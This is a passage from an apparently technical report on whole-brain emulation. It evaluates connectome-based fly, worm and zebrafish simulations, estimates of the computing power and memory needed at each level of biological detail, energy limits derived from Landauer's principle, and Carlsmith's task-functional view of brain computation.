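The fruit fly gives a more encouraging result for simple models. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain, joined by about 50 million synapses. They used one of the simplest spiking models available:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

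Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from its synapses. The constants T (20 milliseconds) and τ (5 milliseconds) determine how quickly the voltage and the input fade. When a neighbouring neuron spikes, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells if the neighbour is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and its voltage resets. A single incoming spike can therefore make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 or more synapses; otherwise several spikes have to add up.

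Shiu and colleagues left only one number free, the 0.275 millivolts. They took the other constants from earlier experiments and models, the synapse counts from the connectome, and the signs of the connections (excitatory or inhibitory) from predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter. All the model's neurons have the same electrical properties, and none fires without input. The model has no gap junctions, neuropeptides or internal states such as hunger.

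Shiu and colleagues first tested the feeding reflex. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube-like mouthpart it feeds with. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, fire in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

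They also activated 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It predicted no response for the other 95, and was wrong about four. The model was therefore 95 percent accurate, but always predicting "no response" would have been 87 percent accurate, because so few types have any effect. Across all 164 testable predictions, the model was right 91 percent of the time. Its 84 percent accuracy on the predictions outside this screen is more informative.

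Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model they suppressed feeding, though not enough to prevent a response to strong sugar, and experiments on flies confirmed both effects. In a separate circuit that controls grooming, two groups of sensory neurons from the antennae connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this. From the synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it strongly.

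The fly model's failures also help show which details matter. A neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by inhibiting a second inhibitory neuron, which frees the cells that neuron normally suppresses. In the model the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Adding a realistic level of background activity might fix this without any finer detail. Another neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies, but the model predicted no such role. Disrupting a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides caused the same feeding problem in flies as silencing Usnea, so this failure seems more likely to come from the model's lack of neuropeptide signalling.

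The fly's 91 percent and the worm's negative R² are hard to compare because most of the fly predictions concern whether a neuron responds or a muscle moves after strong stimulation, while the worm test required predicting the size of the response in every measured pair of neurons. Shiu and colleagues say that their fly model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and they expect it to do poorly in circuits with a lot of neuromodulation. It might do much worse if tested the way Randi and colleagues tested their worm model.

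*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* offers a possible reason why reflexes are relatively easy to predict. In its analysis of the wiring, small, independent groups of neurons best describe the brain's dynamics, and stimulating one group has little effect on neurons outside it. If living flies work this way, the model could predict feeding correctly despite errors elsewhere. For the same reason, correct predictions about feeding would be only weak evidence that the model handles anything else well.

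The minimum standard for an emulation on Zanichelli and colleagues' website requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, spikes at a realistic timescale and at least simple spiking neurons. Philip Shiu's fly model meets most of this, but it treats all its neurons alike apart from their connections and signs. Shiu is also a co-author of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, which discloses that he holds equity in Eon Systems, where he now works. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, an outside assessment, calls his model a genuine whole-brain spiking model, but of a compact nervous system and with highly simplified neurons.

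### Training a fly's visual system to see motion

Shiu and colleagues avoided most unknown parameters by giving every neuron the same values. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) found the parameters by training instead, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They modelled 45,669 neurons in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Each model neuron has a single voltage and does not spike, since many real neurons at this stage of vision do not. All neurons of one type share the same parameters, which left 734 unknown parameters for 1.5 million connections.

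Lappalainen and colleagues used no recordings of neural activity to find these numbers. They trained the network to detect motion in video clips, assuming that the real circuit evolved to do something similar, and then compared its neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten best of 50 trained networks correctly predicted whether each of the 32 cell types with a known preference responds more to light or to darkness. They also identified two families of neuron, T4 and T5, as responding to movement in particular directions. In one clear error, the model predicted the wrong sign for the response of a cell type called Tm4 to a brief flash.

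The researchers also varied how much of the connectome the model included. With full wiring but random settings, the networks still predicted which cells preferred light or darkness, but not which ones detected motion. Trained networks needed the sign of each connection to get the light and dark preferences right. To predict which cells were sensitive to direction, they needed data on which individual neurons connect, but not on how many synapses connect them. Predicting which direction each cell preferred did require the synapse counts. Networks that included only the connections between cell types did poorly.

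Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and those of T5 into another, did not make the model's predictions worse. But when Lappalainen and colleagues reduced all 64 cell types to one excitatory, one inhibitory and one mixed type, the model did no better than with random settings. So for this task the model needed different kinds of neuron, although each neuron could be very simple. The task was motion detection, only one of the circuit's many functions, and the model has no neuromodulation or electrical synapses.

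Modellers have also started to connect such networks to simulated bodies. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of this work, describes a model by Wang-Chen and colleagues in which a vision network built from the connectome helps one simulated fly chase another. Each movement changes what the fly sees next, so small errors in the brain model can build up in a way they would not in a single response. But lifelike movement is weak evidence for a brain model if other software controls the legs. Judging such a demonstration requires knowing which movements depend on the connectome and which come from controllers written or trained separately. A simple check is to shuffle the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did. If the fly behaves just as well afterwards, its wiring was not responsible for the behaviour.

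### Fish, mice and humans

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent body, so experimenters can record from most of its brain at once. Its wiring diagram is still incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues describe three recent models, from teams led by Vishwanathan, Liu and Immer, that use very different levels of detail.

| Model | What it represents | What the modellers used | Result |
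|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwanathan and colleagues | About 3,000 neurons of the brainstem, each with a firing rate | The wiring of one fish, about 75,000 synapses | Predicted how strongly each group of neurons responds to eye position, compared with recordings from 20 fish |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole populations of neurons as single units, with a body and two cameras for eyes | Recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 fish, and the behaviour of 38 | A simulated fish and a robot both held their position in moving water by sight |
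| Immer and colleagues | A video of brain activity, with no separate neurons or wiring | About 1.4 hours of recordings from one fish | In a task left out of the training, did better one second ahead than over longer periods |

The robot reproduces a real reflex without representing any neurons, so passing a behavioural test does not show that a model has the right internal steps. The video model, by contrast, predicts activity throughout the brain, but it has no body and does not represent how the fish's senses cause that activity.

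Simulations of mouse and human brains are larger, but there is less data to check them against. Zanichelli and colleagues regard these simulations as proof of concept. Some teams build biophysically detailed models of pieces of cortex, but they have to infer much of the wiring by algorithm. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and researchers have proofread only a few of them. In a similar volume of human cortex, they have fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 neurons. The largest recordings in mice cover only about a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent of the brain.

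Other teams have used supercomputers and large clusters of graphics processors to run networks that approach the human brain in size. Zanichelli and colleagues call these runs feasibility tests and note that they use simplified biophysics. The runs show that a computer can update that many model neurons, but they provide almost no evidence about which details a brain simulation needs, because nobody has a human connectome or whole-brain recordings at the level of single neurons to compare them with. The review of earlier work in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) lists the "lack of complete biological ground truth" among the central barriers to large-scale simulation.

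### Missing detail or wrong parameters

Modellers usually see only the combined effect of missing detail and wrong parameters. Let k stand for a model's level of detail and p for the parameters its makers have chosen. If E(k, p) is the model's error on new data, and E*(k) is the smallest error that any choice of parameters could give at that level, then:

E(k, p) = E*(k) + [E(k, p) − E*(k)]

The first term on the right is the error from missing detail, and the term in brackets is the error from poor parameters. Adding a mechanism can reduce the first term but increase the second, so a more detailed model can perform worse than a simpler one even if the mechanism is important.

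More recordings do not necessarily help. Suppose that neurons A and B both excite neuron C, with strengths a and b, and that A and B always fire together. Recordings of the three cells reveal the sum of the strengths, say 5, but not the individual values. A model with a = 1 and b = 4 fits the recordings as well as one with a = 4 and b = 1. An experimenter can find out which model is right by silencing A, because C's input would then fall to 4 in the first model and to 1 in the second.

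Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks to model the fly's visual system, and the networks fell into three groups according to how a neuron called T4c responded. In one group T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in living flies. In another it preferred downward motion, and in the third it had no preference. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group beat the group with the opposite preference by less than half a percent. All the networks had the same wiring and level of detail. A modeller who had trained only one might have got the wrong answer and blamed the missing biology. Measuring T4c's preferred direction identifies the right group and also determines the responses of two of the cells that feed into T4c.

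Zanichelli and colleagues consider lack of data a more fundamental limit on current models than hardware. No experiment has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish's brain, and are usually too slow to resolve individual spikes. Wiring and activity data rarely come from the same individual, which matters even for the worm because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age. Most connectomes also lack information about receptors and ion channels, so modellers have to guess or fit these.

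The three fly and worm models that test wiring most directly are consistent with this view to different degrees. Shiu and colleagues' fly model did well with almost no fitted parameters, so the missing data cannot have been essential for simulating the fly's reflexes. Randi and colleagues' worm model did badly even after fitting, so better estimates of the wired connections alone would probably not have fixed it.

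Another way to check for a shortage of data is to see whether a model improves with more. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks to continue recordings from 284 worms, without any wiring diagram. The networks predicted roughly 20 steps of activity, or about 15 seconds. For one type of network, each doubling of the training data reduced the error by a factor of 1.57. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that, if the trend continued, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from around 8,400 worms. The steady improvement suggests that these networks are short of data, but the trend might not continue that far, and a biological model might not improve at the same rate.

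Comparing existing simulations does not distinguish between the two explanations either. Zanichelli and colleagues scored simulations of several animals from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all ten. BAAIWorm has more detailed neurons than the fly model, but it also simulates a different animal, takes its parameters from a different source and was tested differently. If one succeeds where the other fails, any of these differences could be the reason. Zanichelli and colleagues add that not knowing which details are necessary makes it hard to decide which data to collect first.

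### An experiment that would separate them

To find out whether a particular kind of detail matters, a modeller can add it while keeping everything else the same. Neuropeptides in the worm would be a good candidate, because there is already evidence that wiring alone is not enough. The experiment might go as follows:

1. Divide the data before fitting anything. Use some stimuli to fit the models, and reserve other stimuli and all experiments with silenced or removed neurons for the test.
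2. Build two models that are identical except that one includes neuropeptides and their receptors.
3. Build a third model with as many extra parameters as the neuropeptide model, but assign the neuropeptides to receptors at random.
4. Fit all three models to the same data by the same method.
5. Compare their predictions for the reserved experiments, and compare the errors with the variation between living worms.

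If the neuropeptide model does better than both the plain model and the random one, the added detail is useful. If it beats only the plain model, the improvement probably comes from having more parameters to adjust. If all three do equally well, either neuropeptides make little difference to this test or there are too few data to fit their effects properly.

The modeller can check for a shortage of data by repeating the fits with half as much. If the neuropeptide model still improves with more data, it is too early to reject the added detail. If its error has levelled off well above the variation between worms, more data of the same kind will probably not help, and the model may need a different mechanism or a different kind of measurement. The silenced neurons matter because, as with neurons A and B, two models can give the same predictions for every ordinary recording but different ones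 for an intervention.

Lappalainen and colleagues come closest to this for wiring. They kept the training task the same, varied what the model included about the connectome, and tested the results on recordings not used for training. This let them attribute particular successes to the signs, the individual connections and the synapse counts. But they added no chemistry, and their comparisons used the cells' responses to visual stimuli, not lesions.

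Randi and colleagues removed a kind of signalling from the animal instead of adding it to the model. They also built a simulation from their measured responses, and it predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring-based model did. They say the measurements probably supplied better parameters and included signals missing from the wiring diagram. Their comparison cannot show how much each contributed. A model with the same wiring plus a map of neuropeptides, fitted to the same measurements, could begin to separate the two effects.

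Their atlas is already useful for testing other models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of a core group of the worm's neurons. The modellers stimulated one simulated neuron at a time and compared the resulting map with the measured one. This is a harder test than checking whether a virtual worm crawls, because the model has to get each neuron's effect on the others right.

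Better data for such experiments may come from small animals first. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring the input and output of every neuron in the worm by systematic stimulation, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected to see a connectome within about a year for the same zebrafish whose activity Immer and colleagues had used. A modeller could then test whether adding the wiring to a model of that fish's activity improves the model's forecasts. The recordings include nine behavioural tasks, and some of these could serve as new stimuli, but the lesion tests would need other fish.

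## How the computing cost grows with each finer level

Every mechanism a modeller adds to a brain simulation needs computing power as well as data. The computer has to store the new variables and update them at every step, and a human brain has so many parts that even a small addition to each adds a lot of computation. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) at a coarse level of detail, and 10⁴³ at the level of single molecules.

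### Objects, operations and time steps

The usual unit for such estimates is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. A computer's speed in FLOP/s is the number of these it performs each second. The cost of a simulation is the product of three factors:

C = N × f × s

N is the number of objects in the model, f is the number of FLOP needed to update one object once, and s is the number of time steps per second of simulated time. Their product, C, is the computing speed in FLOP/s needed to simulate the brain in real time. A simulation that runs at a thousandth of the brain's speed needs only a thousandth of C.

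For a spiking neural network the size of a human brain, the Roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations per synapse per step, and 1,000 steps a second:

10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The neurons themselves add little computation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a simple spiking neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 10¹¹ of them require at most 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of what the synapses require.

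The Roadmap's table gives 10¹⁸ for this case, which Carlsmith notes is inconsistent with the Roadmap's own method. Most of the other rows are exact products of their factors, so this looks like a mistake. The discrepancy matters little to the Roadmap's forecasts, in which computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 or 6.4 years, depending on the type of computer.

A finer level usually raises both N and s, because smaller things change faster. The time step must be short compared with the fastest process in the model, or the simulation will miss events or become unstable. For example, a molecule takes roughly L²/D to diffuse across a compartment of length L, where D is the molecule's diffusion coefficient. Halving the length of the compartments along a thin dendrite doubles their number and quarters the time a molecule takes to cross each one, so a simple numerical method needs eight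 times as much computation. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions requires 32 times as much. Some methods remain stable with longer steps, but they need more work per step and blur the fastest events.

Chemical bonds vibrate so fast that a simulation of individual molecules needs steps of about a femtosecond, or 10¹⁵ steps a second. Between the Roadmap's spiking network and its molecular model, the number of objects grows by a factor of 10¹⁰, the operations per object by 10² and the steps per second by 10¹², so the shorter time step increases the computation more than the extra objects do.

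### The cost at each level

The Roadmap has no processing estimates for levels 1 and 2, which describe whole modules and brain regions, or for level 11, the quantum level. For the levels between, it has these estimates for a human brain in real time:

| Level | Objects | FLOP per object per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
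| 4. Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ as printed; 10¹⁹ from the factors | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7. Proteins | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10²¹ states and locations | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
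| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

Sandberg and Bostrom call their counts "quite debatable", and some of the figures look too high. For level 5 they assume 1,000 FLOP per compartment per millisecond, but then treat this as the computation for a single step and multiply it by 10,000 steps a second. Their assumption as stated gives 10²¹ FLOP/s.

From level 6 on, the estimate uses 1,000 operations per step for each concentration, the same number as for the whole electrical state of a compartment. But updating a simple chemical reaction takes only a few multiplications. At 10 operations per concentration, level 6 would need 10²³ FLOP/s instead of 10²⁵.

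The table also assumes that every new substance needs tracking in every compartment, 10,000 times a second. That may be right for a messenger molecule that acts within a second inside one branch of a dendrite, but it is wasteful for adenosine, which builds up over a day. Tracking 100 slow chemicals once per neuron, with 10 updates a second and 10 operations per update, would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, a ten-thousandth of what the spiking network needs. So even if Cao is right that a brain model has to include a good deal of chemistry, it may need less computation than the Roadmap estimates for level 6, depending on how local and how fast the relevant chemistry is.

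Zanichelli and colleagues report the Roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, but the original table goes up to 10⁴³. Their upper figure matches level 9, so they seem to have left out the level of single molecules. They do not explain the omission, though elsewhere they dismiss simulating whole brains atom by atom as unrealistic. Molecular simulations typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on the best hardware, whereas an ion channel may take milliseconds to open.

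They also quote a maximum storage requirement of 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, from a separate table of estimates in the Roadmap. This figure appears to be an arithmetical error. The entry assumes 10¹¹ neurons, 10⁴ compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment, which comes to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits. The printed figure is 10¹¹ times larger, as if someone had multiplied by the number of neurons twice.

Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project to simulate the cortex in biological detail, has made much lower estimates, which Carlsmith cites as 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation of the human brain and about 4 × 10²⁹ for a molecular one. The first is a ten-thousandth of the Roadmap's estimate for compartment models. It comes to 10,000 operations per millisecond for each of 10¹¹ neurons. A common count for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations is about 1,200 operations per compartment, so this is enough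 for about eight compartments per neuron, compared with the 10,000 that the Roadmap assumes.

Markram's molecular figure of 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s is close to the Roadmap's level 9 and far below its level 10. With the Roadmap's 10²⁵ molecules at 1,000 operations each, it would allow only 40 time steps a second, far too few to follow molecular motion. Markram's estimate and the Roadmap's level 10 must therefore describe different kinds of simulation. A "molecular" model could track concentrations, assemblies of proteins or the position of every molecule.

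The Roadmap also forecast when a million dollars would buy enough computing power for each level. Its optimistic forecast, based on supercomputers, was 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2019, and its cautious one, based on ordinary computers, was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 2023. By Carlsmith's figures, a graphics processor with about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost roughly $10,000 in 2020, so a million dollars bought about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, counting only the chips. That falls between the two forecasts. At that price, the spiking network's 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would have cost about a billion dollars.

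### Hardware for a fly, a mouse and a human

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate how much computation two models need, rather than covering every level of detail. The simpler model has basic spiking neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and its synapses temporarily weaken or strengthen with use. The researchers compare the models' computing needs with the capacity of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel.

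| Brain | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | Within reach of a modern GPU | Fits comfortably on one GPU |
| Mouse | About 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1 to 2 terabytes, so several GPUs |
| Human | A large cluster, but within the capability of the biggest AI systems | A cluster close in size to xAI's Colossus, in the five-compartment case |

The human estimate can be checked against the formula. Such simulations typically update every synapse each 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. With the Roadmap's 10¹⁵ synapses and 10 operations per update, this comes to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Colossus, as first built with 100,000 GPUs, had a theoretical peak of just over 10²⁰ FLOP/s for numbers stored in 16 bits, and less at higher precision. The same calculation for a fly's 50 million synapses gives 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about half a percent of the theoretical peak of one of those GPUs.

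The mouse estimate must use a method that needs less computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron. They count at least 8,000 synapses per mammalian neuron. Updating each synapse 10,000 times a second would take at least 80 million operations per second, even at one operation per update. Their total makes sense only if most synapses need no computation most of the time.

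An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and uses a formula to account for the time since the last one. For example, if a synapse's effect g fades exponentially with time constant τ, its value after a quiet interval t is g × e^(−t/τ), so the computer doesn't need to calculate the values in between. If neurons fire once a second on average, simulating 10¹⁵ synapses at 10 operations per spike takes only 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the Roadmap's spiking case. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this method to reduce computation by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at high rates, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because their variables change continuously.

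When a brain simulation needs this little computation, the virtual world becomes a significant part of the total. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing environment for all the human senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, which was negligible compared with their estimates for a human brain. But it is more than the 2025 estimate for a whole mouse brain, although a mouse would presumably need a less elaborate world.

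Both 2025 models leave out neuromodulation, glia and long-term plasticity. Zanichelli and colleagues say such a model could not form new memories, so the hardware in the table would not be enough for even the Roadmap's second goal, which includes learning whatever the species can learn. They also leave out the computation needed to fit the model to data, for which they found no reliable general estimate. This computation could be large, because each round of fitting usually involves running the model again.

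*On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) discusses a human-scale simulation by Wenlian Lu and colleagues. The simulation had 86 billion neurons, all of the same simplified type, and 47.8 trillion synapses, and it ran on more than 14,000 GPUs. Lu and colleagues fitted it to brain scans taken at rest and during a visual task.

Wang and Aimone say that this model has roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine, which performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. They infer that the largest machines are about powerful enough to include every synapse. By their own count of 10¹⁵ synapses in the brain, however, the model has closer to a twentieth. If computation grows in proportion to the number of synapses, simulating all of them would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, slightly more than the supercomputer El Capitan's 1.74 × 10¹⁸.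 Their inference still roughly holds, but only for simple neurons. They expect that adding learning and realistic dendrites would require much more computation, and might eventually make neurons take more computation to simulate than synapses.

A real-time simulation may also be too slow to be useful. Wang and Aimone point out that many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months, so researchers would want to run a model much faster than a living brain. To simulate a year in a day, a computer would need 365 times the real-time FLOP/s.

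### Why memory can run out before arithmetic

A computer with too few FLOP/s can still run a brain model slowly. If the model is too big for the computer's memory, running it slowly only works if the computer fetches the parts that don't fit from much slower storage or recalculates them.

The number of objects, not the time step, determines how much memory a simulation needs. Between levels 4 and 10 of the Roadmap, memory grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁰ and computation by about 10²⁴. Memory is therefore most likely to be the tighter limit for coarse models, which store many numbers and perform few operations on each.

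The mouse simulation needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one GPU can easily provide. But it also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest GPU memory that Zanichelli and colleagues mention is 288 gigabytes, so it would take four to eight of those GPUs to hold it. If a human neuron needed as much memory and computation as a mouse neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes and at most 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. With chips that each provide 288 gigabytes and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the arithmetic would take fewer than 350 chips, but the memory would take between 4,500 and 9,000.

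Carlsmith describes one of Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulations, in which the synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. This saves memory but requires more arithmetic. It works only if the wiring follows a rule that the computer can repeat exactly, so it would not help with a copy of a particular person's brain.

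Even when the model fits, the chip may sit idle most of the time because data arrives too slowly. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but read only 5 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory. In the Roadmap's spiking network, each connection takes up 8 bytes and needs 10 operations per step. The chip can fetch about 6 × 10¹¹ connections a second, so it performs about 6 × 10¹² operations a second, less than 1 percent of its capacity. The level 5 model needs far more computation overall, but each compartment takes up 10 bytes and needs 1,000 operations, which would keep the same chip busy half the time.

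A brain model spread over many chips also has to send spikes between them. Wang and Aimone explain that a supercomputer can easily update neurons independently, but communication between the neurons soon takes far more time. Lu and colleagues reduced this traffic by dividing their GPUs into groups. GPUs in the same group exchanged data directly, while messages between groups went through a designated bridge, which cut the number of overlapping routes. The program also overlapped sending, calculating and receiving, so the chips spent less time idle.

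In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom considered processing speed a more serious problem than storage. Zanichelli and colleagues now think that memory capacity and the connections between chips are the main hardware limits for simulating mammalian brains, partly because they have in mind models that need less computation, and partly because processors have improved much faster than the rest of the computer. According to figures they cite, peak FLOP/s have tripled every two years, while in the same period the rate at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates would make processing about 59,000 times faster, memory reading 110 times faster and links 29 times faster. Sandberg and Bostrom had seen an early form of this trend and suggested that brain emulation might need many small processors with their own memory instead of a few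 powerful ones.

Neuromorphic computers take this approach by placing memory next to the circuits that use it. Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such machines would have as many neurons as a human brain, but reaching 10¹⁵ synapses would take nearly 8,000.

### What 20 watts can erase

The brain's energy use puts a different kind of limit on how much computation could be necessary. The argument rests on Landauer's principle, a result in physics about the cost of erasing information. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 whatever it held before leaves only one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is about 0.693. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to absorb at least that much. At temperature T, this means releasing heat of at least

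E = kT ln 2

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, E is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain uses about 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Carlsmith also quotes a 2016 paper by Sandberg that puts the limit at 1.6 × 10²², based on 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. That energy is too low for body temperature and would be correct at about −137 °C. The formula gives the same value if you use the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, which is probably how the error arose. Correcting it lowers the limit by a factor of 2.3.

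The brain almost certainly erases far fewer bits than this. Much of its energy goes into keeping cells alive, and its signalling uses far more energy than the theoretical minimum. Splitting one molecule of ATP in a cell releases roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, nearly 30 times the minimum needed to erase a bit. If erasing each bit took at least one ATP molecule, the limit would fall to about 2.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second.

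Landauer's principle applies to the simulating computer too. If each FLOP erased only one bit at room temperature, a computer running at the Roadmap's 10³⁰ FLOP/s would produce about 3 gigawatts of heat, equal to the output of several large power stations. At 10⁴³ FLOP/s, it would produce 3 × 10²² watts, more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Real chips produce far more heat per operation. The Roadmap cites a 2004 study in which DeBenedictis expected heat to limit large parallel computers built with conventional technology to between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP/s. Even the Roadmap's estimate for compartment models, 10²² FLOP/s, is above that range.

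### From erased bits to FLOP

The limit on erased bits suggests a limit on FLOP/s, though it doesn't establish one. When a neuron turns thousands of inputs into a single spike, many different input patterns produce the same output, and the neuron discards the differences between them. If the brain's useful work consists of steps like this, its energy supply limits how many it can carry out. A molecular simulation at 10⁴³ FLOP/s would perform more than 10²¹ operations for every bit the brain could possibly erase. Nearly all of them would calculate details such as how water molecules collide, and the brain doesn't use a record of those collisions. A program that carried out only the brain's useful steps should therefore need far less computation.

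Turning this into a limit of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s requires assuming that one FLOP can do at least as much useful work as erasing one bit. This is reasonable for simple logical steps, because each FLOP consists of many of them. But a physical process may erase few bits and still be hard to calculate. Simulating every force on a protein as it folds takes an enormous number of operations, although a real protein folds without any such calculation. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating every force, but similar shortcuts may not exist for every process in the brain.

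The argument also assumes that the brain's useful steps erase information. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for a reversible step, one whose input can be recovered from its output, so a brain that computed reversibly could exceed the limit. Reversible computing seems unlikely in warm tissue, where random collisions quickly destroy the traces of earlier states. Engineers have found it difficult too. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the best reversible circuits in 2008 still used about 100 times the theoretical minimum energy.

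Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, but he finds related arguments persuasive, including some that do not depend directly on Landauer's principle. Several, though not all, of the experts he consulted were quite confident in them. He estimates a less than 10 percent chance that matching the brain's performance takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

That estimate assumes the computer has the right software. Someone copying a brain without understanding it lacks that software, so the copy may need far more operations than the brain's energy supply could power.

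## Reaching the same functions by other algorithms

Simulating a brain's parts takes a lot of computation, but someone who only wants the brain's abilities can use any program that has them. The amount of arithmetic that program needs may depend little on how many synapses or ion channels a brain contains. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares large language models with aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of a bird's wings, feathers and muscles.

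### Bricks for a steel bridge

Joseph Carlsmith calls a model "task-functional" if it performs the brain's tasks. Unlike an emulation, it need not follow the brain's causal steps or contain anything that resembles a neuron. In his 2020 study, he asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, assuming somebody had written or trained the right software.

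*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of that study, explains the approach with an analogy. You want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Only one bridge like it exists. If it is brick, you can count the bricks. If it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel. If you arrive at 100,000, you can be confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you don't know how many fewer would do, because you have studied one example and not the limits of bridge-building.

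Carlsmith adds that it makes little sense to ask how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge, and he has the same doubt about asking how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to a brain. The analogy also helps explain why emulation takes so much computation. A builder who just wanted to cross the river would use brick arches. Copying the steel bridge girder by girder would take a huge number of bricks, and the copy might still fall down because brick is weak under tension.

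A typical instruction on the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied takes about three clock cycles. A simulator that updates all 3,510 transistors twice per cycle therefore performs about 21,000 updates per instruction, whereas an emulator that implements the instruction set directly might need a few dozen operations. Carlsmith similarly warns that his own estimates may be too high, partly because his main method could overestimate the capacity of an ordinary computer.

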